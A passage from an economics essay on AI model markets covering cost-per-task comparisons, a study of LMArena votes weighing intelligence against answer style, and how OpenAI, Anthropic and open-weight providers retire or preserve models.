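| $2 | $1.30 | $0.80 |
| $4.50 | $1.68 | $1.68 |
| $10 | $2.50 | $3.60 |

The cheap model is the better buy unless a failure costs more than 4.5 times as much as an attempt by the advanced model. A failed program may only waste a few minutes of a hobbyist's time, but it could cost a bank far more than the price of using any AI model.

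A buyer could also use both, trying the cheap model on every task and the advanced model only on the failures. If the advanced model can do everything that the cheap one can, the buyer still gets 85% of tasks done, for an average of $0.45 per task instead of $1. The cheap model completes most of the tasks, but 78% of the money goes to the advanced one. If checking whether the cheap model has succeeded costs more than $0.55 per task, the buyer would do better to use the advanced model for everything.

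The cheap model is a greater threat to older models of about the same ability. An older model that also completes 65% of the tasks but costs $0.50 per attempt has no advantage in completion rate or price, so its customers would need some other reason to keep using it.

Prices are an imperfect guide to which model is more productive per unit of compute. Competition between the companies that run an open model should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The price of a closed model has to help pay for its developer's research and may include a large profit. If the closed model lost too many customers, the developer could lower the price and still cover the running costs.

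### How much users value style

On the website LMArena, people type a request, see answers from two randomly chosen models, and vote before finding out which models wrote them. Reputation, price and the trouble of switching can't influence these votes, so they show what people think of the answers themselves.

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used about 85,000 of these comparisons to estimate how much people value a model's ability and the style of its answers. Caoui estimated that users were 38% better off with the models available in July 2025 than with those available a year earlier if they picked the best model for each request, and 54% better off if they stayed with one developer.

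To find out how much of the gain came from intelligence, Caoui imagined the 2025 models with their new abilities but with the average style of 2024. For people who picked the best model each time, 61% of the gain remained. For people who stayed with one developer, 58% remained. The rest came from changes in length, layout, tone and readability. The importance of intelligence also depended on the task:

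| Use | Share of the gain from intelligence | Share from style |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 71% | 29% |
| Mathematics | 68% | 32% |
| Writing | 65% | 35% |
| Practical advice | 56% | 44% |

These figures may understate the role of intelligence, because Caoui counted longer answers as a change of style, when longer answers may also be more complete.

Caoui estimates that nearly everyone prefers a more capable model, but that people disagree about style. About 53% like emojis in an answer to a typical request, and 47% would rather not see them. About one person in six would lose at least as much from the removal of emojis as they would gain from a 37-point rise in the model's test scores (out of 100). A new model can therefore seem worse to a large minority even if almost everyone prefers its greater ability.

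Gains in one ability can also come with losses in others. Models with higher coding scores did better on coding and mathematics, but after accounting for general knowledge, people liked their answers less for at least half of writing requests. Caoui suggests that developers may be giving up some fluency to improve coding.

Blind votes on single answers leave out much of what keeps people using a model, such as an app's memory of past conversations, the effort of learning how a new model behaves, and attachment built up over months.

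### How developers retire models

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users who were attached to GPT-4o objected, and within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers. Caoui cites this as a case of people preferring a model's style even though its replacement was more intelligent. In November, OpenAI described GPT-5.1 as "warmer by default and more conversational".

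In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. According to the company, subscribers had asked for more time to move their projects and had liked GPT-4o's warmth, and this feedback had helped shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI removed the model.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. Only subscribers could choose it, and they had to select it because a newer model was the default. If one user in twenty had a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% meant hundreds of thousands of people.

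OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but tried to give its successors the quality that users missed. Users' preferences helped a trait outlast the model that made it popular. The same could happen with a lineage of ems only if someone knew how to transfer one em's manner to another.

A developer may retire a model even if its users pay more than it costs to answer them. According to Anthropic's 2025 statement on retirement, the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number of models. Suppose it costs $2 million a year to reserve hardware and staff for a model, and each million tokens brings in $1 more than it costs to produce. The developer then has to sell two trillion tokens a year from that model to break even. Most of the hardware reserved for a large AI model may sit idle if it has only a few loyal users, whereas an em lawyer with one loyal client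 could rent a single machine.

Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It has promised to keep the weights of its public models for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and records any preferences the model expresses about future models. Anthropic hasn't promised to act on these preferences, so they have an effect only if its staff choose to consider them.

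Nobody can retire an open model in the same way, because once a developer has published the weights, other companies can keep selling access to the model. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models on OpenRouter that at least ten companies were running, and 137 run by only one. A model with only one provider would disappear from the marketplace if that company dropped it. But anyone who had saved the weights could run it again, even if it had no paying customers left.
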